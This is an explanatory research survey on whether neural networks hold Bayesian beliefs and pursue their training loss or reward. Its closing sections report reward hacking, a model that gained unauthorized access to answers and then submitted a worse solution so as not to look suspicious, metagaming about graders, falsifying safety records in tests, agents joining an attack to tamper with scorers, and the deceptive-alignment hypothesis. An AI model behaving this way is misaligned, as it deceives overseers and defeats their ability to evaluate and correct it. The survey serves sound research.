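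Other researchers vary the wording of their questions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles a model states with its choices in concrete cases, and varies how those cases are framed. One case is a choice between a treatment programme that certainly saves 100 people and a risky one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences. It words each question about a pair of values, such as privacy and security, in five ways so that the effect of one phrase is not mistaken for a value. Varying the wording makes a measured preference more trustworthy, but a preference that appears only after averaging over wordings is a weak guide to any single action.

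The hardest test is whether a model will act to get the outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measures a model's utilities and then offers the outcomes as incentives. The measured utilities often failed to influence behaviour. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Consistent rankings are therefore evidence that a model's preferences are stable, but much weaker evidence of what it will do to satisfy them.

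## Networks that learn to predict like Bayesians

Training on log loss gives a reason to expect a network to behave as if it had a prior. This reason is more direct than the fact that an observer can often fit a prior to a system's choices afterward. Suppose a network must forecast each item in a sequence from the earlier items, and the sequences come from many different sources. The forecasts with the lowest average log loss are those of a Bayesian who starts with a prior over the sources and updates it on the items so far. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The argument may also apply to language models, which forecast each token from the text before it.

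### From log loss to Bayes' rule

Training repeats four steps.

1. The computer draws a task τ at random, with probability P(τ).
2. It generates a sequence x from that task, with probability P(x | τ).
3. The network forecasts each item from the items before it. It gets no other information about the task.
4. Gradient descent changes the parameters to lower the log loss of these forecasts.

Since the task is hidden, the network sees each sequence with probability

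P(x) = Σ_τ P(τ) · P(x | τ)

Let q(x) be the product of the probabilities that the network gave to the items that occurred. Its total log loss on the sequence is −ln q(x). Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, compare this with the loss of a forecaster who uses P(x) itself. On average, the network's loss is higher by

E[−ln q(x)] − E[−ln P(x)] = E[ln(P(x)/q(x))] = KL(P‖q)

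This difference is never negative. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q(x)/P(x) and averaging gives E[ln(q/P)] ≤ Σₓ q(x) − 1 ≤ 0. The network therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only if q(x) = P(x) for every sequence that can occur, so log loss is a proper scoring rule for whole sequences as well as single events.

At the minimum, the network's forecast for the next item is the one that P implies:

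P(next | earlier) = Σ_τ P(τ | earlier) · P(next | τ, earlier)

where P(τ | earlier) is proportional to P(τ) · P(earlier | τ). That last relation is Bayes' rule. The forecast averages over the tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier items. Nobody programs the rule into the network, and its parameters stay fixed while it reads a new sequence.

Now let each task be a coin whose probability of heads, b, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A particular sequence with h heads and t tails has probability

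∫ bʰ(1 − b)ᵗ db = h! t! / (h + t + 1)!

If every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand, a particular sequence of three heads and one tail has probability 1/20, and the same sequence followed by another head has probability 1/30. The probability of heads on the next toss is the ratio (1/30)/(1/20) = 4/6, or about 67%. After h heads and t tails, it is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), a formula that goes back to Laplace.

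The forecast is lower than the observed 75% because some of the coins that gave three heads in four tosses were fair or nearly fair and did so by chance. Across all training sequences that begin this way, the fifth toss is heads two times in three. A network that forecast 75% would have an average log loss of 0.654 on that toss, compared with 0.637 for a forecast of 4/6.

The "prior" here is the distribution of tasks in training. If the designers had used only two kinds of coin in equal numbers, with 20% and 80% heads, the best forecast after the same four tosses would be 13/17, or about 76%. Like the character frequencies in Chow's reader, this prior describes how often cases occur, not what anyone believes. For a language model, nobody can write the prior down. The tasks are whatever processes produced the training text, and developers chose them only by choosing the text.

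*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for a real network to reach the Bayesian minimum. Some setting of its parameters must produce the Bayesian forecasts, and training must find that setting. In *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) address the first condition for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They construct a transformer that approximates the Bayesian forecast for Gaussian process regression, a standard way to fit curves to noisy points. Experiments are needed to test whether training finds such a setting.

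### Small networks with known answers

Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells, which carry a memory from one item to the next, on sequences of ten coin tosses. To forecast correctly, a predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far, so heads-tails and tails-heads should leave it in the same state. The network's memory states, plotted in two dimensions, formed a grid very similar to a grid of these counts.

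*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to 14 kinds of task for which the Bayesian answer could be calculated. In ten, LSTM networks trained on log loss to forecast the next observation. In the other four, they trained on reward to choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. After training, the networks' outputs were "virtually indistinguishable" from those of the ideal Bayesian.

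Mikulik and colleagues also looked for the same computation inside the network. They trained a second network to translate the first one's memory states into the Bayesian's summary of the evidence, and another to translate in the opposite direction. The first translation worked well, but the second did not always preserve the outputs. They suspect that the network stores more than it needs, such as the order of the tosses. In the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks had states that matched the Bayesian's fairly closely, so similar states alone are weak evidence that a network is using Bayesian beliefs.

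Newer experiments with transformers support the derivation on simple problems. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a trained transformer with the exact Bayes estimator for its training distribution and finds the two very close. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), transformers trained on sequences of 20 items almost perfectly matched the Bayesian's uncertainty at that length. The error grew gradually on sequences of 30 and 50 items. The derivation doesn't cover these longer sequences, because they never contributed to the training loss.

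Genewein and colleagues tested another prediction of the theory. They trained networks on coins with uniformly drawn biases, then searched for a prompt, a short sequence placed before the tosses, that would make the networks forecast well for a different set of coins. If the networks are Bayesian, a prompt works as evidence. Evidence can narrow a uniform prior to a single peak but cannot produce two separate peaks, so no prompt should prepare the networks for an equal mixture of coins with 20% and 80% chances of heads. They found no such prompt, even when it could contain arbitrary numbers in place of tosses, although retraining all the parameters on the mixture did work.

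### When the prior is not the training distribution

A Bayesian whose prior covers only the training tasks adapts badly to anything else. If it has seen only coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, it never puts the probability of heads above 80%, even after a hundred heads in a row. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether transformers have this limitation.

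In their experiment, a task was a hidden list of eight numbers. Each input was another list of eight numbers, and its output was the sum of the products of matching entries, plus noise. The transformer saw up to 16 inputs one at a time and predicted each output from the examples before it. It trained on squared loss, for which the best prediction is the Bayesian's average. The researchers varied the number of training tasks and compared the transformer with two ideal predictors, one with a prior over only the training tasks and another, ridge regression, with a normal prior over all possible tasks.

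With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards the second, ridge regression. The threshold lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Below it, more training data per task brought the transformer closer to the first predictor, and above it, closer to ridge regression. The transformer approached ridge regression even though a standard run included thousands of sequences from each task and the first predictor has the lowest possible training loss. As a result, it performed somewhat worse on its training objective but could solve tasks it had never seen.

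Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks, though it is still close to Bayesian for a broader prior that nobody specified. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and adding or widening layers raised it. Knowing the loss and the training tasks is therefore not enough to work out what prior a network will behave as if it had.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

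Researchers cannot compare a language model with an exact Bayesian answer when nobody knows the prior, but they can check for consistency. Take the coin predictor after three heads in four tosses, when its forecast of heads is 4/6. If the next toss is heads, the forecast rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 4/7. The average of the two, weighted by the predictor's own probabilities, is

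(2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 2/3

A Bayesian who thinks the order of the tosses doesn't matter cannot expect its forecast to move in a particular direction on average. This is the martingale property.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a drug trial to explain why a model's average prediction should not change when it fills in missing data. In the example, 50 of 100 patients have results. If a language model generates the other 50 and its average prediction changes, it has used data it made up as evidence. The researchers tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models by giving them data, letting them continue the sequence many times, and checking whether the average drifted.

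Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 more tosses. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-4 also did worse on coins than the older GPT-3. The researchers suggest that training to follow instructions may be responsible. That would fit the theory, because this later training has a different objective from predicting text.

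A model can fail a martingale test and still be using Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who thinks that a coin's bias might drift can expect its forecasts to drift too, and ordinary text contains many sequences in which order matters. In a drug trial, drifting forecasts are still a mistake, because the order of the patients is irrelevant by design. A model that always forecasts 50% passes the test perfectly, so passing doesn't prove that a model updates well.

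Later work uses the same property and others. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies it directly to a model's predictive probabilities under different prompting methods, and *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) extends it to networks that output actions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable models update more consistently with the theorem. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), beliefs decoded from a model's internals at first followed Bayes' rule more closely than its stated beliefs did, but the updating deteriorated as the games went on.

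*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models with and without reasoning on a fictional laboratory problem with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior and the probability of each result for each class, so the correct answer could be calculated. Models that answered without reasoning diverged from the correct answer after a few experiments. By the end, the probability they gave the true class was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments.

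With reasoning, the newer models gave almost exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout. In a harder version of the task that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the difficulty but reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

The derivation concerns forecasts that the network produces directly, whereas the reasoning models succeeded by writing out Bayes' rule and applying it to a prior in the prompt. A model can do this without having a stable prior of its own. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of real future events and found evidence that they may lack one. A set of answers is incoherent if, for example, it gives a film a higher chance of scoring at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. When each question came in a separate conversation,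 more than half of the sets of answers were incoherent for almost every combination of model and probability rule. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma. Apparently, the models can keep their answers consistent when the earlier ones are visible, but do not rely on the same beliefs each time.

### Beliefs without preferences

A trained coin predictor has something like a belief, because its memory summarizes the tosses, changes with new evidence and causes its forecasts. But the third sense of agency requires a system to contain goals as well as beliefs, and the predictor has no preference for how the coin lands. A gambler who has bet on heads and one who has bet on tails can both use the forecast of 4/6, and training would produce the same network for either of them.

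Ortega and colleagues, citing Savage, describe minimizing expected loss over tasks as the standard objective of Bayesian decision theory. The description fits the formula, which treats a forecast as an action and scores it by log loss. But for networks that must act in the world, they "depart from the log-loss" and introduce a reward function to specify what the network should achieve. In Mikulik and colleagues' slot-machine tasks, the reward favored picking the better machine, and trying an uncertain one while enough turns remained for the information to be useful. The designers supplied that reward separately from the distribution of tasks.

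The designers' choices also determine how the network responds to risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that networks trained this way maximize only average reward, so they would choose a 50% chance of a reward of 2.1 over a certain reward of 1. They also act in unfamiliar situations as if the probabilities were known. Changing the training procedure produced networks that were sensitive to risk or to unknown probabilities.

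Training with log loss can produce purposeful behaviour without any reward if the data record the choices of someone with a purpose. Ortega and colleagues describe a network that trains to predict what an expert would do in each task. If the evidence makes it two-thirds likely that the first slot machine is the better one, the network predicts that the expert will choose it with probability 2/3, and chooses it with the same probability. This strategy, called Thompson sampling, minimizes log loss in predicting the expert, but it doesn't generally earn the most reward. Language models train on text written by people with goals, so they too can learn to produce goal-directed behaviour. The goals come from the data and not from the log loss, because good predictions of an expert who was trying to lose would have just as low a loss.

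### Do stated beliefs match actions?

If a language model has beliefs that guide what it does, the probabilities it states should help explain its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Separate conversations kept the stated probability from influencing the choice.

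Their first test is whether the stated probability includes all the information about the disease that the model uses to make its choice. Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses the disease in 60 of them and rules it out in the other 40. If the model is an agent that acts on its stated belief, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 45% of the first group and 7.5% of the second are actually ill, the choices contain information that the stated probabilities left out.

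The second test is whether, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model shifts towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. The researchers search for a set of relative values that would make the shift consistent, rather than assuming one, and the model fails only if none exists. This test is needed because a model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass the first.

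Yamin and colleagues prove that passing both tests is equivalent to behaving like some nearly rational agent who holds the stated beliefs. A nearly rational agent tends towards actions with higher expected utility but may choose partly at random, so this standard is much weaker than Savage's.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted the disease from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama and by about 5% to 6% for the others. On the second test, nine combinations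 clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version of the condition, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

The models' stated probabilities therefore explain much, but not all, of what they do. A model could fail the first test only because it rounds 28% and 32% to 30% when stating them but acts on the unrounded figures. It could also fail because it treats a missed disease as worse for older patients and so diagnoses them more readily, if older patients are also more often ill. Yamin and colleagues rule out the second explanation by assuming that utility depends only on the action and the disease. Without an assumption like this, a utility function could be found to fit any behaviour.

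Passing the tests would also be limited evidence. The researchers describe it as failing to falsify the stated belief, and note that a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. A model that passed would act as if it had some utility function over diagnoses in these cases, but the tests would not show what that function was or whether the model had the same one elsewhere.

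The researchers also tested whether the models' probabilities were consistent with the probability axioms, by checking whether a model's overall probability of disease equalled the weighted average of its probabilities for different groups of patients. The models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor, and those that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this one.

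### The log score as a utility

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, propose to get preferences from the forecasts themselves. They represent an agent as a probability distribution P over outcomes and let its utility for an outcome o be

W(o) = ln P(o)

They call this choice "dictated by the training objective", since language models are trained to give high log probability to text. They aim to analyse a network as a coalition of subagents, such as a helpful persona and a hostile one, and to find out when all the subagents gain from combining.

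In their main model, the combined distribution is proportional to a weighted geometric average of the subagents' distributions. They prove that with only two possible outcomes, two subagents with different distributions can never combine so that one gains and neither loses. For example, if two subagents give heads probabilities of 60% and 80%, an equally weighted combination gives it about 71%. The first subagent's average utility rises from −0.67 to −0.63, because it considers heads more likely than tails and the combination raises the probability of heads. The second subagent's falls from −0.50 to −0.63. With three or more outcomes, all the subagents can gain.

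The first subagent's gain shows how this utility differs from the training loss. If heads really comes up 60% of the time, changing the forecast from 60% to 71% raises the expected log loss from 0.67 to 0.70. Training would therefore reverse this change, even though the change increases the subagent's utility.

Reading the log score as a utility requires assuming that predicting an outcome means favouring it. Lee and colleagues take this idea from active inference, the theory behind the active predictor described earlier. But an active predictor's goal is a distribution separate from its forecast. The assumption has odd results for a plain forecaster. If a network put the chance of a fault at 30% after an alarm, its utility would be −1.20 for a fault and −0.36 for a sound machine, so it would prefer the machine to be sound. If further evidence raised the chance to 90%, it would prefer a fault.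 In Savage's theory, learning that an outcome is likely does not make it more desirable.

The proposal also assumes that an agent acts by sampling from P. An expected-utility maximizer with utility ln P(o) would not do this. If P gives heads 70%, sampling from P has an average utility of −0.61, while always producing heads has −0.36. Sampling is optimal only if the agent also values variety, measured by the entropy H(Q) of the distribution Q from which it acts. The quantity to maximize is then

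E_Q[ln P(o)] + H(Q) = −KL(Q‖P)

which is highest when Q = P. This agent is nearly rational in Yamin and colleagues' sense, but log loss is not evidence that a network values variety, any more than that it values likely outcomes.

This reading is most plausible when a language model writes text, because the model then acts by sampling from its forecast of the next token. It tends to produce tokens to which it assigns high probability, but a tendency to write certain words is not a preference about what they describe. For example, a model can continue a story about a burglary without preferring that a burglary happen. Lee and colleagues' general definition of an agent lists its probabilities and its welfare function separately, and some of their first results hold for any welfare function. The equation W = ln P is an additional assumption, and the impossibility result for two outcomes depends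 on it.

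## Whether a trained network pursues its loss

Every trained network has a loss in the sense that engineers used one to select its parameters. Whether the network also has the goal of reducing that loss, and selects its outputs to do so, is a separate question. Lee and colleagues treated a network's training loss as a guide to what the network values. People do the same less formally when they say that a language model wants to predict text or that a game-playing network wants points.

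In reinforcement learning, training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss, so the question becomes whether the network pursues its reward. For example, a network might control a video game character that is rewarded only for touching a coin, which in training is always at the right-hand end of the level. A network that runs right every time earns the full reward. It might do so to get the reward, to reach something that coincided with the reward in training (the coin or the end of the level), or from a habit of moving right. These possibilities lead to different behaviour once conditions change.

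| What guides the network | The coin is on the left | The way to the right-hand end starts with a detour to the left | The network learns that points now come from the left wall, not the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Goes left | Takes the detour | Goes to the left wall |
| The coin | Goes left | Takes the detour | Goes to the coin |
| The right-hand end | Goes right | Takes the detour | Goes to the right-hand end |
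| Habit | Goes right | Gets stuck | Goes right |

### One training step

The earlier network with one parameter, w, cannot pursue its loss. Training moved w towards 3, and the finished network multiplies its input by 3. The correct answer and the squared error existed only in the training program, which an engineer can delete without changing the network's outputs. The loss also can't be worked out from the finished network, because minimizing the absolute error would also have led to w = 3.

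Reinforcement learning works in a similar way. Suppose the game network goes right with probability σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as before and

z = v + u·c

The input c is 0.5 if the coin is on the right and −0.5 if it is on the left. The parameter u determines how much the coin matters, and v is a general tendency to go right. Both start at 0, so the network goes right half the time.

In the first round the coin is on the right, the network happens to go right, and the training program records a reward of 10. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, then changes each parameter by

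η · reward · (the rate at which ln P(chosen action) changes with that parameter)

The rate is 1 − σ(z) = 0.5 for v and half that, 0.25, for u. With a learning rate η of 0.1, v becomes 0.5 and u becomes 0.25. The next time the coin is on the right, z is 0.625 and the network goes right with probability 65%.

The reward entered this calculation only as a multiplier. The network computes its output from c, u and v, and never receives the number 10 as an input. Using the network after training doesn't require calculating a reward.

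The same step also raised the probability of going right when the coin is on the left from 50% to 59%, although the network had never been rewarded for doing so. As long as the coin is always on the right in training, every reward adds twice as much to v as to u. By the time the network goes right 99% of the time in training, it would go right 94% of the time with the coin on the left. It has mostly learned to go right, even though the reward was for reaching the coin.

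This network is too small to represent a reward. A large network might contain computations that predict how a program will score its output, and if those computations lead to rewarded actions, the same kind of training step strengthens them. The arithmetic of training therefore shows that a network need not pursue its reward, but it doesn't rule out that a network could.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues from five premises that reinforcement learning will not generally produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. In one example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin.

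1. Reward makes the computations that led to a rewarded action more likely to recur in similar situations.
2. When the AI puts trash away, those computations are about trash and bins. Pressing the button strengthens them, but does not by itself create computations about the button.
3. The most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimizer is to act for the sake of reward already and have training strengthen that. Early in training there is no more reason to expect this than to expect the AI to act for the sake of the room's blue walls.
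4. Selecting agents for high reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as much.
5. By the time an agent can work out that pressing the button would change its own parameters, it already cares about something else, such as putting trash away. Pressing the button would turn it into an agent that presses buttons, and less trash would end up in the bin, so it leaves the button alone.

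Turner concludes that reward will not be the main thing such agents value, though they may value it somewhat. The essay compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things. It also rejects an argument based on theorems showing that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest possible reward, because the theorems depend on conditions that real training does not meet. For example, they require the agent to try every action at least once, but a real AI that did so would soon destroy itself.

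A second conclusion is that a reward function is not a utility function. On this view, a designer who rewards putting trash away is choosing which computations to strengthen, not stating how good a clean room is. Turner extends the point to loss functions, which fits the earlier finding that engineers can replace one training loss with another without changing their aim.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. These methods adjust a network according to the rewards its actions received, without a separate model that predicts what actions will lead to. Turner had not analysed language models that train first on text and then on reward. The essay also leaves open whether training on a wide range of tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, because such thoughts would help in all of them. Today's leading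 language models are trained in both ways. Their training text includes many exams, graders and software tests, so they can reason about scoring before they receive any reward, which weakens the third premise.

### Why a network might aim at reward anyway

The fourth premise holds only if the model is rewarded exactly when it completes the task. Suppose an automatic test wrongly rejects correct programs in 5% of coding tasks. A model that writes correct programs earns the reward 95% of the time, while one that works out what the test checks might earn it every time. Critics of Turner's essay therefore argue that a network that aims at low loss would reach a lower loss, which is a strong reason to expect training to find it. Scoring is rarely perfect, so a network that aims at the task and one that aims at low loss would earn different rewards even in ordinary training.

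Defenders respond that this explains why training would favour such a network but not how training would produce one. Gradient descent makes small changes to computations the network already performs, and actions the network never tries receive no reward. The critics answer that the same reasoning would make it surprising that language models, which started from random parameters, learned to use the meanings of words. They also doubt the comparison with evolution, because many people want thriving grandchildren, and further selection would strengthen that desire.

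The critics have shown that a network has an incentive to reason about its scoring, but the strength of that incentive depends on the task. The network gains little if scoring is nearly perfect or hard to predict, and may gain a lot if scoring is often wrong in predictable ways.

Another reply is that a model-free algorithm can train a network that does its own planning. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the designers sometimes swap them. If a network without memory trains while the better machine is on the left, it learns to choose left. After a swap, it keeps choosing left until more training changes its parameters.

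Now suppose the network has a memory, receives its past payouts as inputs and trains through many swaps. If an ideal player is 99% sure that the left machine is better, each failure there multiplies the odds in favour of the right machine by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Ignoring further swaps, the odds go from 1:99 to 4:99, 16:99, 64:99 and 256:99, so the player should switch after four failures in a row. A trained network can approximate this strategy with its parameters fixed. It uses information about reward to get more reward, even though the algorithm that trained it did no planning. However, it pursues the payouts it observes, so if someone fed it false payouts, it would follow those.

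Some systems plan over reward explicitly, and Turner's argument doesn't apply to them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess and Go, searches ahead like the earlier chess engine and favours moves with the highest estimated chance of winning. Developers can also have a chatbot generate several answers, use a reward model to score them, and return the one with the highest score. Each system as a whole selects outputs for their estimated reward, but the network inside the chatbot, which only generates the candidates, need not.

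### Learned optimizers

The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave an influential account of networks that plan. Training searches through possible parameters, and it may produce a network that itself searches, for example through possible plans. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the standard by which it ranks plans its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can differ from the training loss because training evaluates only what the network does.

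For example, a game-playing network might simulate several sequences of moves and choose the one that takes it furthest to the right. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, this network gets as much reward as one that searches for the quickest route to the coin. Many algorithms fit the training data, and Levine treats the question of which one training selects as a problem for mathematicians.

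A network could have a goal unrelated to its loss and still keep its loss low. It would have to understand that it is in training, expect training to change its goal if it performs badly, and want its goal to survive. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment. Such a network would pursue a low loss during training only to protect its goal, and might stop once its loss no longer affected what happened to it.

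Turner's fifth premise also involves an agent that protects its existing goal, but that agent avoids the reward button because pressing it would change the goal. In Hubinger's case, the network seeks a low loss because a high loss would change its goal. An agent that wants to preserve its goal can therefore either seek reward or avoid it, depending on how it expects training to change that goal.

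Learned search and a wrong goal don't always occur together. The network with parameters u and v does not search, yet it fails when the coin moves. A network that searches could have exactly the intended objective and still achieve it by means its designers would reject.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the coin experiment in CoinRun, a video game with monsters and other obstacles (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They trained networks with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin next to the wall at the right end. When they put the coin at random places in new levels, the networks still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for something other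 than what earned the reward in training.

The result shows that a network can earn a high reward throughout training without learning to pursue the source of that reward. It is less clear what the network pursued instead. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end passable to see whether the network was trying to reach the wall or just moving right. The network reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right.

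PPO also trains a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current position. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic and the part that chose actions had therefore learned different correlates of the coin, so the system had no single substitute goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained network got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple program that switched randomly between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right got it in 55.50%. In one level the network jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind the network. A habit of moving right, combined with skill at avoiding obstacles, would explain most of these results. But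 Langosco and colleagues found that their network missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin, so the coin may have had a small influence.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence of a substitute goal. A network earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. These detours are hard to explain as a fixed habit of movement. But the network sometimes also tried to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many it had, so it was responding to the look of keys rather than their use.

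Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: that it seeks some goal, or that it reacts to its immediate surroundings by fixed rules. They tested the definition on a small grid, where the goal-seeking explanation fitted paths to the goal's old location much better. However, they had generated those paths themselves, using the shortest route. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments, so the claim that the CoinRun network had a goal rests on how its behaviour looks.

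More varied training largely solved the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a network trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. As with u and v, the network learns to follow the coin once following the coin and moving right sometimes earn different rewards. This remedy requires designers to know which correlation to break, and it does not show whether the network pursues the coin or the reward, because either kind of network would get the coin.

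### Reward hacking and reasoning about scores

Unlike the CoinRun networks, language models often have information about their training, and they sometimes find ways to get a high score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Reward hacking is in one way the reverse of goal misgeneralization, where the network scores badly because it pursues something else.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the recent evidence. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking in several leading models. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues found that reasoning models training on coding tasks sometimes wrote that they intended to cheat. Reward hacking alone does not show that a model pursues reward. A model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip" may do so from habit,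 just as the game network goes right from habit.

Other cases are harder to explain as habit. Anthropic reported in 2026 that one of its Claude Mythos models had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers in a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that only maximized its immediate score would have submitted the correct answers, but this one took into account how someone might judge the score.

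Researchers can also look for such reasoning inside a model. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's activations and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is evidence that the representation helped the model earn reward, which a probe alone could not have shown.

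Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied how such reasoning develops. They read the reasoning of versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a stage of reinforcement learning that preceded any safety training. "Metagaming" is their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of a task, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its answer. Over training, it became more common in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of samples with an explicit remark that the model was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the model had not trained on tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a scenario where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

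These findings concern what the model considered, which may differ from what it pursued. In one scenario, the model answered a survey privately and then had to send a copy of its answers to a safety board. Over training, the model reasoned about more possibilities for what earned reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout this stage, so the increase in reasoning about scores did not depend on frequent success.

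The effect of safety training is also unclear. In a scenario where the model can falsify safety records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of this stage and the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model came to act well for the intended reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about scores. In another scenario, where a high test score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

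According to Greenblatt (2026), who took part in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the most common reason OpenAI's agents gave for joining the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was to learn how their test's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Agents with this motive are pursuing a score, which is closer to reward than a coin or a key is, but it is the score of the task at hand rather than the quantity that changed their parameters in training.

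### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues a grader's approval and one that does what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the styles were swapped. If each copy then writes in the style that it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

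The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models often recognized this as a test and chose what they thought the testers wanted to see. The documents also had to include a party whose preference conflicted with the grader's, because when they described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the models could not just imitate what they had read.

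The researchers first tested the method on three models: one trained to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks when the two conflicted.

They then applied it to four saved versions of o3 from the same stage of training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the earlier ones did. The versions differed much less when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader rather than to authorities in general.

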